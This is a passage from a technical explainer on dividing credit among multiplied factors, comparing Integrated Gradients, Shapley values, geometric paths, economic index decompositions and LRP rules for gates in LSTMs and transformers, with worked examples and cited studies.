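2. Add the exchange rate, which is 1 before it moves and 1.5 afterwards. With neither factor moved, the product is 1. With exactly one moved, the two possible products are 12·1 and 1·1.5, which sum to 13.5. With both moved, it is 18. The list is now [1, 13.5, 18].
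3. Multiply the entries by 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, add them up, and multiply by the amount's change of 1. The result is 8.58.

With n factors, the weight for k moved factors is k!(n − 1 − k)!/n!. Each new factor requires one pass through the list and adds one entry to it, so the work for one attribution grows with the square of n. For 20 factors, the passes cover about 200 list entries in total. A sum of several products needs one such calculation for each product. This is fast for a formula with a few long products, but a multilinear function of 20 variables can contain more than a million products.

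### The geometric path

Along the straight line, each factor changes by equal amounts in equal times. Each factor can instead grow at a constant percentage rate, like a bank balance earning compound interest. Factor i then follows bi·(xi/bi)ᵗ, and its speed at any moment is its current value times ln(xi/bi).

In a pure product, this makes the division simple. The amount earns credit at a rate equal to its speed times the current price and exchange rate. Its speed is the current amount times ln(5/4), so the rate of credit is current spending times ln(5/4). For the price it is current spending times ln(12), and for the exchange rate it is current spending times ln(1.5). The proportions never change along the path, so completeness fixes the attributions:

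Ai = [f(x) − f(b)] · ln(xi/bi) / ln(f(x)/f(b))

Spending grows by a factor of 22.5, and the logarithms 0.223, 2.485 and 0.405 add up to ln(22.5) = 3.114. The attributions are 6.16, 68.64 and 11.20.

| Method | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives at the initial values | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Derivatives at the final values | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| IG and Shapley value | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
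| Geometric path | 6.16 | 68.64 | 11.20 | 86 |

The price gets more credit on the geometric path because it rises twelvefold. Halfway along that path, it has completed only 22% of its increase, reaching √12 ≈ 3.46 times its starting value, while the amount and the exchange rate have completed nearly half of their changes. Most of the price increase therefore comes late, when the other two factors are already high.

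The straight-line and geometric paths nearly agree when the ratios are smaller. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) compares actual sales of 10 units at $1 with a forecast of 16 units at $2, a gap of $22. The straight line attributes $13 to price and $9 to volume, and the geometric path attributes $13.11 and $8.89. Changing one factor at a time, starting from actual sales, gives $16 and $6 if volume changes first, or $10 and $12 if price changes first, so the order determines whether the price or volume forecast looks worse.

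### Straight in which coordinates?

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the geometric path is a straight line. If the firm recorded the logarithm of each factor, spending would be exp(y1 + y2 + y3), and IG applied to this formula would give 6.16, 68.64 and 11.20. These attributions differ from the ones IG gives for the original factors, even though the spending is the same. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) derives the general rule that when each feature has its own change of scale, the attributions along a path in the new coordinates equal those along the corresponding path in the old ones.

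Changing units or moving the zero point keeps a straight line straight, so IG gives the same answer in kilograms and tonnes, or in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Taking logarithms bends the line, so IG's answer can change. The Shapley value stays the same because it uses only the function's values at the corners, which don't change when the axes are relabelled. Sun and Sundararajan cite a proof that no order-preserving change of scale affects it. Whether IG and the Shapley value agree therefore depends on the coordinates. With logarithmic inputs, spending is no longer multilinear and the two methods give different answers.

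*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), which applies IG to changes in banks' forecasts, makes the related point that IG doesn't depend on the order of the factors but still depends on the path. Averaging over orders or changing all the factors together keeps their arbitrary numbering from affecting the result, but it doesn't determine which scale to use.

### Zeros and changes of sign

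The geometric path can't start at zero, since any percentage of zero is zero, and it can't cross zero either. This rules out the all-zero baselines common in machine learning.

The usual remedy is to replace zero with a tiny positive number. Mei and Lin do this for bank loans, where the expected loss is the amount owed times the probability of default times the fraction lost if the loan defaults. A loan that didn't default has an actual default value of 0, so they substitute a number such as 10⁻¹⁵. They calculate that this keeps the total loss on a portfolio of 40,000 loans within about a dollar of the true figure, and suggest testing other values.

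Even when the total is accurate, the division can depend on the number substituted for a zero. Suppose the manufacturer's amount starts at 0 instead of 4, so that spending rises from 0 to 90. The amount's attribution is 67.20 if 0.001 replaces the zero, 83.34 with 10⁻¹⁵, and 84.85 with 10⁻²⁰. As the substitute shrinks, the attribution approaches the entire 90, because the amount stays close to zero until the other factors have almost finished moving. The straight line needs no substitute and gives the amount 42.92.

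### Price indices and the Divisia integral

In the 1920s, the economist François Divisia proposed a price index that adds up small percentage changes in prices, weighting each good by its current share of spending. A matching index does the same for quantities, and multiplying the two gives the total change in spending. For a single product, measuring change by ratios removes the joint term, so the manufacturer's 22.5 is exactly 1.25 × 12 × 1.5, whatever the path.

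With several goods, the path matters again because the spending shares change along the way. Suppose a household buys 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of milk at 1 each. Bread then doubles in price, and the household switches to 5 loaves and 15 bottles. Spending rises from 20 to 25. If prices change first, they raise spending from 20 to 30, an increase of 50%. If quantities change first, spending stays at 20, and prices then raise it to 25, an increase of 25%.

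These are the standard Laspeyres and Paasche price indices, which use the old and new quantities respectively. Balk (2005), in *Divisia price and quantity indices*, finds that every index comparing two periods corresponds to a line integral along some curve. He describes a classical view in which Divisia's integral justifies chaining, which means multiplying the indices for successive short periods. Economists can use chaining because prices and quantities actually passed through intermediate values, which monthly or yearly data record. There is no such history for an image's change from black to its final pixels.

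### Energy use and the logarithmic formula

Energy analysts divide changes in energy use among factors such as economic activity, the mix of industries and the energy each industry needs per unit of output. Boyd and Roop (2004) dislike a leftover joint term because the division may have little meaning if too much of the change remains unassigned. They note that the Laspeyres index and most applications of the Divisia index leave such a residual.

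In *A new energy decomposition method* (2001), Ang and Liu introduced a version of the logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI) to solve this problem. It applies the geometric path's rule to each industry or fuel and adds up the results. They chose it because it leaves no residual and its results for subgroups add up consistently to the total. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005) reports that LMDI was preferable in a comparison of several methods, and offers a practical guide for users who find the literature too technical.

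The straight line also has both of these advantages, so they don't favour the logarithmic formula. De Boer (2018) found that Bennet's and Montgomery's decompositions are complete for individual industries and for whole sectors. Bennet's method uses ordinary averages and matches IG for two factors, while Montgomery's uses the logarithmic formula. The choice between them depends on whether equal amounts or equal percentages are more natural steps, and on whether the data contain zeros.

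### Birth rates and the argument for averages

Demographers compare overall rates that depend on a population's make-up and the rates within each group. The US birth rate fell from 19.435 per 1,000 people in 1940 to 15.899 in 1988, a decline of 3.536. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, divides this decline between changes in birth rates within age and sex groups and changes in the population's age and sex structure. With 1940 as the standard, the effects are 2.940 and 0.620, which together exceed the decline by 0.024. Evelyn Kitagawa's 1955 method uses the average of the two years instead, and its effects of 2.928 and 0.608 add up exactly to the decline.

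Kitagawa argued that rates and composition were both changing during the period, and that a change in one was likely to affect the other, so their averages were the logical weights. This is an argument for moving the factors together. Das Gupta adds a practical reason: four factors produce 11 joint terms, and dividing them among the factors makes the results easier to interpret. He says this doesn't change conclusions about the factors' relative importance. That is reasonable for the birth rate, where the joint term is less than 1% of the decline, but in the spending example the joint terms make up 39 of the 86.

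Das Gupta's three-factor formula is the same as IG's. He uses it to compare Austria's birth rate of 12.512 in 1981 with Chile's 32.845. Fertility among women of childbearing age accounts for 10.440 of the difference, the proportion of women who were of that age for 10.559, and the proportion of women in the population for −0.666. He cautions that such effects don't establish causes.

The choice of factors can matter far more than the path. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser whose search ads get 100 clicks both before and after their cost per click rises from $1 to $2. Its content ads go from 100 clicks at $0.01 each to 10,000 clicks at $0.02 each. Total spending rises from $101 to $400. Both costs per click have doubled, but the average over all clicks has fallen from about 50 cents to 4 cents because most clicks now come from the cheaper content ads. Applying IG to total clicks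 times average cost attributes about −$2,397 to average cost. Applying it to each kind of ad separately attributes a combined $150.50 to the two costs, which is positive, as one would expect when both costs rise.

Averaging can also hide a disagreement between results. Labour economists use a similar method, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, to estimate how much of a gap between two groups comes from differences in their characteristics. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) shows that the choice of reference group can reverse the conclusion. The Shapley value averages the results for the two reference groups, but the paper argues that this average can be the same in cases a researcher may want to distinguish. For instance, explained gaps of 10 and −10 average to 0, and so do two explained gaps of 0.

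### Investment returns and the separate interaction term

Investment analysts often keep the joint term separate. In *Determinants of Portfolio Performance*, Brinson, Hood and Beebower (1986) compared the returns of 91 large US pension plans over ten years with what each plan would have earned by holding its normal mix of assets in market indices. On average, the plans lost 0.66 percentage points a year by changing the mix and 0.36 through their choice of securities. The joint term, which the paper labelled "other", averaged only −0.07 points a year, but it ranged from −1.17 to +2.57 across individual plans, so analysts can't assume it is negligible for any one plan.

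Later writers gave the term a new name, "interaction", and disagreed about its use. *Performance Attribution* (Bacon, 2019) reviews the dispute. Damien Laker considered the term valuable and sometimes more informative than the other effects. David Spaulding preferred to calculate it, examine it and then either assign it or report it separately. Bacon sees no need to calculate it, because it is not an active part of managers' investment decisions. Like many firms, he includes it in the effect of choosing securities.

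This is a one-at-a-time path with a reason for its order. If a manager first decides how much to put into each asset class and then picks securities, the picks apply to the amounts already chosen. In the earlier investment example, this order credits 2.5 to the larger holding and 150 × 3% = 4.5 to the better securities, compared with 3.25 and 3.75 under IG.

A draft of the *Guide for Best Practices in Return Attribution Reporting* (2025) from CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, rejects the equal split as potentially misleading. It recommends showing the interaction separately or combining it with selection, and disclosing which effect includes it. Its reason is that managers commonly choose the asset mix before the securities. This reasoning would not help the manufacturer, because its departments act independently and the exchange rate moves on its own.

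## Repeated factors: x1²·x2 and higher powers

IG and the Shapley value agree on every multilinear function, but they can differ when a factor is squared. From (0, 0) to (2, 3), x1²·x2 rises from 0 to 12. Moving either feature alone leaves the output at 0, so if the features move one at a time, the second to move gets credit for all 12. The Shapley value averages these two orders, so each feature gets 6.

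On the straight line, the features are 2t and 3t at moment t. The partial derivative with respect to x1 is 2·x1·x2 = 12t², which averages 4 along the line, so x1 gets 2·4 = 8. The partial derivative with respect to x2 is x1² = 4t², which averages 4/3, so x2 gets 3·4/3 = 4. IG therefore gives x1, the squared feature, twice as much credit as x2.

The same calculation works for any monomial, a single product of powers. Let mᵢ be the exponent of feature i and M the sum of all the exponents, and start from a baseline of zero:

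1. At moment t, every feature is t times its final value, so the monomial is tᴹ·f(x).
2. Differentiating with respect to xᵢ brings down the exponent mᵢ and removes one factor of xᵢ. The partial derivative at moment t is therefore mᵢ·tᴹ⁻¹·f(x)/xᵢ.
3. The average of tᴹ⁻¹ between 0 and 1 is 1/M. Multiplying by the feature's change, xᵢ, gives

IGᵢ = (mᵢ/M)·f(x)

The sizes of the features don't affect their shares. In x1²·x2, x1 gets 2/3 of the credit at (2, 3) and also at (0.01, 1000). For a baseline other than zero, the rule applies to powers of the changes, such as d1²·d2, where d1 and d2 are the changes in x1 and x2 from the baseline.

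The same rule follows from writing x1²·x2 as a product of three separate factors, x1·x1·x2. This product is multilinear in the three factors, so each gets a third of the credit, and x1 gets two thirds because it appears twice. IG therefore gives the same result as a Shapley value that treats each copy of x1 as a separate player, whereas the ordinary Shapley value treats both copies as one player and changes them together.

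### A hundred factors against one

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses a more extreme case, x1¹⁰⁰·x2 at (2, 2) with a baseline of zero. The output is 2¹⁰¹. The Shapley value gives half of this to each feature, while IG gives 100/101 to x1 and 1/101 to x2.

They consider the equal split unsophisticated and intuitively wrong, because the formula is known and treats the features so differently. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations*, a later paper by the same two researchers, adds the principle that a feature should get credit in proportion to the number of times the formula multiplies by it. This is mostly an appeal to intuition, but the effects of small changes support it. Anywhere on the straight line, raising x1 by 1% multiplies the output by about 2.7, while raising x2 by 1% increases it by only 1%.

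There is also a good case for equal shares, since removing either feature loses the whole output. If the features can only be 0 or 1, as when they record whether a word appears in a text, then x1¹⁰⁰ always equals x1, so x1¹⁰⁰·x2 and x1·x2 agree on every possible input. The Shapley value gives x1 a share of 1/2 for both functions. IG from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives it 100/101 for the first and 1/2 for the second, because IG evaluates the model at values such as 0.5 that a yes-or-no feature never takes.

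Even for features that vary continuously, the exponent depends on which features the data contain. The volume of a cylinder is π·r²·h, so IG gives the radius 2/3 of the credit and the height 1/3. If the data contain the area of the base instead of the radius, the volume is area times height, and IG gives each of them half. The Shapley value gives each feature half in both versions.

The exponent rule is therefore most useful when intermediate values are meaningful and the chosen scale is natural. Equal shares are easier to defend when the question is which features had to be present. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists and recommend choosing one to suit the application.

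### Synergies and Taylor terms

Most models are not single monomials, so both methods need a way to break a function into parts. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define a feature group's synergy as what the group adds to the output beyond the baseline output and the synergies of all its smaller subgroups. For x1·x2, the pair's synergy is the joint term d1·d2.

Their example is a + b·x1² + c·sin(x2) + d·x1·x2², with constants a, b, c and d and a baseline of zero. The constant a is the baseline output. The synergy is b·x1² for x1 alone, c·sin(x2) for x2 alone, and d·x1·x2² for the pair. A pair's synergy is zero when either feature is at its baseline. They proved that, for a given baseline, every function splits into synergies in exactly one way.

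The economist John Harsanyi noticed in 1963 that the Shapley value divides each synergy equally among its features. This division depends only on the synergy's size and which features it contains. IG's division also depends on the synergy's formula, and a Taylor expansion shows how.

A Taylor expansion rewrites a smooth function as a sum of monomials in the changes d1, d2 and so on, with coefficients that come from the function's derivatives at the baseline. IG is linear, so its attributions for the whole sum are the sums of its attributions for each term, and the exponent rule applies to each term separately. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach to compare fourteen attribution methods.

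When the input to x1²·x2 moves from (1, 1) to (2, 3), the changes are d1 = 1 and d2 = 2, and the output rises from 1 to 12. Multiplying out (1 + d1)²·(1 + d2) gives five terms besides the constant.

| Term | Value | IG: x1 | IG: x2 | Shapley: x1 | Shapley: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2·d1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| d1² | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| d2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2·d1·d2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
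| d1²·d2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 6.33 | 4.67 | 6 | 5 |

The methods disagree only about the last term. A coefficient, such as the 2 in 2·d1·d2, makes a term larger but doesn't affect each feature's share of it. The exponent rule holds only for powers of the changes, so applying it to the whole change of 11 would wrongly give x1 two thirds, or 7.33.

The same calculation works for functions with infinitely many terms. The function x1·exp(x2) rises from 0 to 2.718 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its terms are x1, x1·x2, x1·x2²/2, x1·x2³/6 and so on. IG gives x1 all of the first term, half of the second, a third of the third, a quarter of the fourth and so on. These shares add up to 1.718, which leaves exactly 1 for x2. The Shapley value gives x1 the first term and half of every other term, so x1 gets 1.859 and x2 gets 0.859. IG gives x2 more than the Shapley value does because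 x2 has the higher powers.

Deng and colleagues propose that each Taylor term should be divided in full among only the features it contains. IG and the Shapley value both meet this standard, so it doesn't determine how to divide d1²·d2.

### From monomials to smooth models

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved a theorem that extends the term-by-term account to analytic functions, which match their Taylor series near every point. The theorem requires linearity and a continuity condition, which says that as a Taylor approximation includes more terms, its attributions must approach those for the function itself. Linearity extends a rule for monomials to all polynomials, and continuity extends it from polynomials to analytic functions. IG is therefore the only method that meets both conditions and divides credit for a monomial among its features in proportion to their exponents.

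The theorem reduces the choice of method to the choice of a rule for monomials, but it doesn't show that the exponent rule is the right one. The Shapley value is also linear and satisfies the same continuity condition, so the same argument leads to it if equal shares replace exponent shares. Sarpong and Commey similarly remark that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

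The proof also needs a Taylor series that converges all the way from baseline to input, and not every analytic function has one. For example, the Taylor series around 0 of the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which is common in neural networks, converges only for inputs between −π and π. At an input of 4, adding more terms makes the approximation worse, although the IG integral is still easy to calculate. A broader continuity condition would avoid this problem by allowing any sequence of polynomials whose values and slopes approach those of the model. Such polynomials exist for every smooth function on a bounded box.

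Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The sharp corner at zero makes these networks non-analytic. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* extends the result to them by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve that can approximate it as closely as desired. As the curves approach the original units, the IG attributions approach those of the original network, provided that no part of the straight line runs along the corners.

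### Curved paths can produce any shares

The exponent shares depend on all features moving at the same rate. Suppose instead that feature i follows xᵢ·t^pᵢ from a baseline of zero, with pᵢ > 0. A feature with a larger pᵢ makes more of its change towards the end of the path.

Let S be the sum of mⱼ·pⱼ over all the features. The monomial at moment t is then f(x)·tˢ, and feature i earns credit at the rate mᵢ·pᵢ·f(x)·tˢ⁻¹. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

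Aᵢ = [mᵢ·pᵢ/S]·f(x)

If all the pᵢ are equal, they cancel and leave IG's rule. For x1²·x2, setting p1 = 1 and p2 = 2 gives each feature half the credit, because x2 moves later, which makes up for its lower exponent. With p1 = 1 and p2 = 6, x1 gets a quarter and x2 gets three quarters.

Setting pᵢ = sᵢ/mᵢ gives feature i the share sᵢ, so any positive shares that add up to 1 are possible. In x1¹⁰⁰·x2, equal shares require p2 to be 100 times p1, so if x1 moves at a steady speed, x2 has completed only 37% of its change when x1 has completed 99%.

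The same curve explains the cylinder. Along a straight line in base area and height, the area grows in proportion to t, so the radius grows in proportion to √t. That makes p = 1/2 for the radius and p = 1 for the height. Multiplying each exponent by its p gives 2 × 1/2 = 1 for the radius and 1 × 1 = 1 for the height, so each gets half the credit.

The same speeds usually divide credit differently for different monomials. With p1 = 1 and p2 = 2, x1²·x2 divides equally, but x1·x2 gives 1/3 to x1 and 2/3 to x2. No fixed set of speeds can reproduce the Shapley value's equal split for both. Choosing a new path for each monomial can justify almost any division of credit, so the shares mean little without a reason for the path.

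### Does reporting pairs avoid the division?

One response is to assign the joint term to the pair instead of dividing it. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) introduced Integrated Hessians, which measures interactions between pairs of features by applying IG to IG's own output, as in the comparison of x1·x2 with its additive look-alike. The result for x1 paired with itself is supposed to be x1's main effect, which is what remains of its attribution after subtracting its interactions with other features.

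In the earlier comparison, only half of x1·x2 went to the pair, and a quarter went to each feature separately, because x1's first attribution is still a product of both features and the second application divides it like any other product.

In general, the method gives feature i alone a share of mᵢ²/M² and the pair of features i and j a share of 2·mᵢ·mⱼ/M². For x1¹⁰⁰·x2, it attributes 98% of the output to the main effect of x1 and 2% to the interaction, although x1 has no effect without x2.

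Janizek and colleagues demonstrate Integrated Hessians on a network that computes exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two features is on and 0 otherwise. IG gives both features zero whether they are both off or both on. Integrated Hessians distinguishes these cases by assigning a negative interaction when both are on, but the amounts can be wrong. The polynomial x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 computes the same function for inputs of 0 and 1. At (1, 1), each feature's own synergy is 1 and the pair's is −2, but Integrated Hessians assigns 1/2 to each feature and −1 to the pair.

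They also tested the method on simulated data with 20 interacting pairs among ten features. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network and measured how quickly its error grew. When the interactions had the form tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), Integrated Hessians found the strongest pairs sooner than every other method except a much slower estimate based on Shapley values. It also performed well on simple products. But halving every product's score doesn't change the ranking, so this test can't detect the leak.

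Integrated Hessians can rank interactions in the wrong order when the exponents differ. In x1·x2 + 10·x3¹⁰⁰·x4, with every feature going from 0 to 1, the interaction between x3 and x4 is ten times as large as the one between x1 and x2. Integrated Hessians gives x3 and x4 only 0.20, compared with 0.50 for x1 and x2.

Butler and colleagues apply IG three times to study groups of three features, but this still gives much of the group's credit to smaller groups. For x1·x2·x3 with a baseline of zero, only 6/27 of the output, about 22%, goes to the group of three. The rest goes to single features and pairs, none of which can produce any output while the other features are zero.

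### Keeping the product whole

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fix this with an augmented version of Integrated Hessians. It gives each single feature and each pair its own synergy in full, and uses the original method only on terms with three or more features. They also propose Sum of Powers, which differs only in how it handles those larger terms. For x1²·x2 from (1, 1) to (2, 3), both methods assign 3 to x1, 2 to x2 and 6 to the pair.

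*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) compares several methods on x1 + x1·x2². From (0, 0) to (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 10. The x1 term contributes 1, and the interaction term x1·x2² contributes 9.

| Method | x1 alone | x2 alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Shapley value applied twice | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
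| Sum of Powers | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Only Sum of Powers gives x2 alone zero credit, which is correct because the output is 0 whenever x1 is 0. Applying the Shapley value twice similarly misplaces credit, so the problem comes from applying a method twice rather than from the straight-line path.

Baniecki and colleagues explain that repeated methods move x1 again while measuring how x2 affects x1's attribution. Their alternative keeps x1 at its final value. IG gives x1 an attribution of 1 when x2 is 0 and 4 when x2 is 3, so x2 adds 3 to x1's attribution. x1 raises x2's attribution from 0 to 6. These two effects add up to the pair's 9.

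Their method can report the two effects separately, as the influence of each feature on the other's attribution. These effects are 3 and 6, which are one third and two thirds of x1·x2², so they follow the exponent rule again. With the Shapley value in place of IG, the two effects are 4.5 each. IG and the Shapley value give the same total for the pair, but dividing that total between the features still requires choosing a rule.

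A similar choice arises when a term has more features than the largest group a method reports. A method that reports only single features and pairs must divide x1²·x2·x3 among them. Sum of Powers starts from IG's shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 and divides each feature's share equally between the two pairs that include it. The Shapley-Taylor index, an extension of the Shapley value to interactions, gives each pair a third.

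| Method | x1 alone | x2 alone | x3 alone | x1 and x2 | x1 and x3 | x2 and x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Sum of Powers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The augmented method still gives credit to single features here, because it protects only interactions between two features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest methods like Sum of Powers for finding strong interactions of a particular size, and repeated methods for emphasising interactions of every size up to that one. For x1²·x2·x3, however, no pair has any effect without the third feature, so the pairs' shares are not real effects of those pairs, even with the zeros in the last two rows.

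Reporting credit for groups of three features would keep this term whole, and reporting it for groups of every size would remove the need to divide any credit. But a model with 20 features has 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in total.

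## Gates, thresholds and logical AND: products inside networks and trees

In x1²·x2, the model squares one feature before multiplying. Many models transform both features first, so that the output has the form f = g1(x1)·g2(x2). The area rule still works for such products if the graph shows the values of the two factors instead of the features. Write G1 = g1(x1) and G2 = g2(x2). The partial derivative of f with respect to x1 is G2·g1′(x1), so every path method gives x1

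A1 = ∫ G2·g1′(x1) dx1 = ∫ G2 dG1

The credit for G1 is the area under the path that the two factor values trace, with G2 plotted against G1. A straight line in the features usually becomes a curve in the factor values. For x1²·x2 with a baseline of zero, G1 = x1² grows in proportion to t² and G2 = x2 in proportion to t. The area under that curve is 2/3 of the rectangle, the same share that the exponent rule gives x1.

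A factor can also return to its starting value. In the product x1²x2, suppose x1 goes from −1 to 1 while x2 goes from 0 to 1. Then x1² falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1. Changing x1 from −1 to 1 with x2 fixed doesn't change the output, so x1's Shapley value is 0. IG credits x1 with 2/3 of the final output, which is 1. x1 loses 1/6 in credit while its square falls, because x2 is still small, and gains 5/6 while its square rises.

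### A gate that opens early

A gate is a factor that controls how much of a signal gets through. A common form is sigmoid(g)·v, where v is the signal and the sigmoid turns the gate's input g into a number between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). From (0, 0) to g = 4 and v = 2, the gate opens from 0.5 to 0.982 and the output rises from 0 to 1.96. The partial derivative with respect to v is the gate's current value, so IG gives v

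2 · ∫₀¹ sigmoid(4t) dt = [ln(1 + e⁴) − ln 2]/2 ≈ 1.66

and completeness leaves 0.30 for g.

| Method | Gate g | Signal v |
|---|---|---|
| Gate first, then signal | 0 | 1.96 |
| Signal first, then gate | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Shapley value | 0.48 | 1.48 |
| IG | 0.30 | 1.66 |

The gate is already half open at the baseline, so the signal would add 0.5 × 2 = 1 even if g stayed fixed. The path divides only the joint term, 0.482 × 2 = 0.96. IG gives the gate 31% of this term rather than half, because the sigmoid rises steeply at first and then levels off. Halfway along the path, the gate has made 79% of its change and the signal 50%.

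Opening the gate further reduces its credit. At g = 40, the output is 2.00, hardly more than before, but IG gives the gate only 0.03, because the gate opens almost completely while v is still near zero. A low attribution can therefore mean that a gate is wide open rather than unimportant, since closing it would still remove the whole output.

### Where networks multiply

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and stores information in memory cells. At each step, an input gate multiplies the new signal, a forget gate multiplies the old contents of the cell, and an output gate multiplies what the cell passes on. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, also use multiplication in their attention layers. For each word, an attention layer computes a weight for every word in its context, multiplies each context word's value vector by its weight,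 and adds the results. Many transformers, including Meta's Llama models, also have gated feed-forward layers, which multiply two signals computed from the same word.

IG needs no special rule for these products because it differentiates the whole network with respect to the inputs. The curve that the gate and signal trace as the inputs change determines how credit is divided at each internal product. If both depend on the same single input, that input gets all the credit regardless of the division. The division matters when they depend on different inputs, such as when one word controls the gate and another supplies the signal.

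### Rules for passing credit backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the backward method that *MambaLRP* adapted, does need a rule for dividing credit between the factors of each product. One option, the signal-take-all rule, gives all the credit to the signal and none to the gate. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, defend it on the grounds that gates control the flow of information and are not information themselves.

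They also derive the rule by approximating the product around the nearest point where it equals zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so at that point the signal is zero and the gate already has its final value. Only the signal changes between that point and the actual input. In the gate example, the rule gives v the full 1.96, as if the gate had changed first.

The equal-split rule, which *MambaLRP* used for its gates, gives each factor half the credit for the product. AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, uses it for attention weights and values. The rule matches the credit from a straight-line path in the factor values only if both factors start at zero, but a sigmoid gate with an input of 0 already has a value of 0.5. In the gate example, the equal split therefore gives the gate 0.98, slightly more than any monotone path from (0, 0) can give it.

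Some researchers instead divide the credit in proportion to the sizes of the two values. This rule does not correspond to any fixed path, and a factor's share changes when its unit of measurement changes. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) adopts a proportional rule for a network applied to brain scans, because the gate and the signal in its gated attention both contribute to the attention weights. It avoids comparing the raw values, whose scales are unbounded.

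### Testing the rules on LSTMs

In *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019) compared four rules on two tasks with known answers. An LSTM read a sequence of random numbers and had to add two of them in one task and subtract them in the other. It could recognise the two numbers by their slot in the input. For each task, the researchers trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell and explained their outputs on 2,500 test sequences. The correlation between a number's value and its credit should be 1 if the network adds the number and −1 if the network subtracts it.

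They also tested the rules on an LSTM that classifies sentences from film reviews. They removed up to three words from each sentence, starting with those with the most credit, and measured how far accuracy fell. On their scale, removing random words scores 0, and choosing words by how much removing each one alone changes the predicted probability scores 100.

| Rule | Addition: correlation for each number | Subtraction: correlation for each number | Word removal |
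|---|---|---|---|
| Signal takes all | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.985, −0.993 | 97 |
| Equal split | 0.290, 0.515 | 0.077, −0.289 | −3 |
| Proportional | 0.008, 0.101 | 0.031, −0.084 | 15 |
| Proportional, absolute values | 0.070, 0.124 | 0.012, −0.230 | −1 |

Signal-take-all easily does best on the arithmetic task, but the task suits a rule that gives gates no credit. The researchers designed it so that only the numbers, not the markers that identify them, should get credit. In these small networks, the numbers pass through the signal. The rule's results got worse when the LSTM had more memory cells, and Arras and colleagues suspect that the gates then carry some of the numbers' values too. The word-removal result is stronger evidence for the rule, because the film reviews were not designed to favour the signal.

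The same LSTM chapter includes a game in which signal-take-all fails. A player moves left and right along a line and picks up coins, which count only after the player has found a moneybag. An LSTM learned to predict the final reward from the sequence of moves. It stored the fact that the player had the moneybag and used it to open an input gate, which let later coins through to a counter.

When the researchers explained a prediction with signal-take-all, the coins got credit and the moneybag got none, even though the reward would have been zero without the moneybag. Signal-take-all always treats the gate as changing first, so it can't credit an event that acts only by opening a gate. The equal split and the proportional rule both credited the moneybag and the moves that led to it. These examples come from individual games, not a measured comparison.

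### The same choice in attention

For attention, the counterpart of signal-take-all holds the attention weights constant and gives all the credit to the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares this values-only rule with AttnLRP on BERT, an older transformer for classifying text. It judges both against leave-one-out, which masks each word in turn and records the change in the output.

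On single sentences from film reviews, the values-only attributions correlated with leave-one-out at 0.52, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP. On full-length reviews the two methods were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. IG did worse than both, at −0.05 on sentences and 0.00 on full reviews. A second test removed words progressively, from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and scored how well the attributions separated important words from unimportant ones. AttnLRP did slightly better on the sentences (0.83 against 0.79), and the values-only rule did better on the full reviews (6.75 against 6.36).

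Other models give a different ranking. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) used sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The choice should depend on the verb's subject, so they checked how often the subject was among the two words (or parts of words) with the most credit.

| Model | Values only | AttnLRP |
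|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| BERT large | 0.560 | 0.641 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.690 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.747 | 0.885 |

AttnLRP is clearly ahead on Llama, the newest of the three families, and behind on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why. Neither this comparison nor the one by You and colleagues isolates the rule for products, because AttnLRP also passes credit back through the softmax and the values-only rule doesn't. The softmax is the function that turns raw scores into positive attention weights adding up to 1. You and colleagues attribute much of AttnLRP's error to this step, especially in the middle and later layers. Llama's gated feed-forward layers contain further products, and the results don't show their effect separately.

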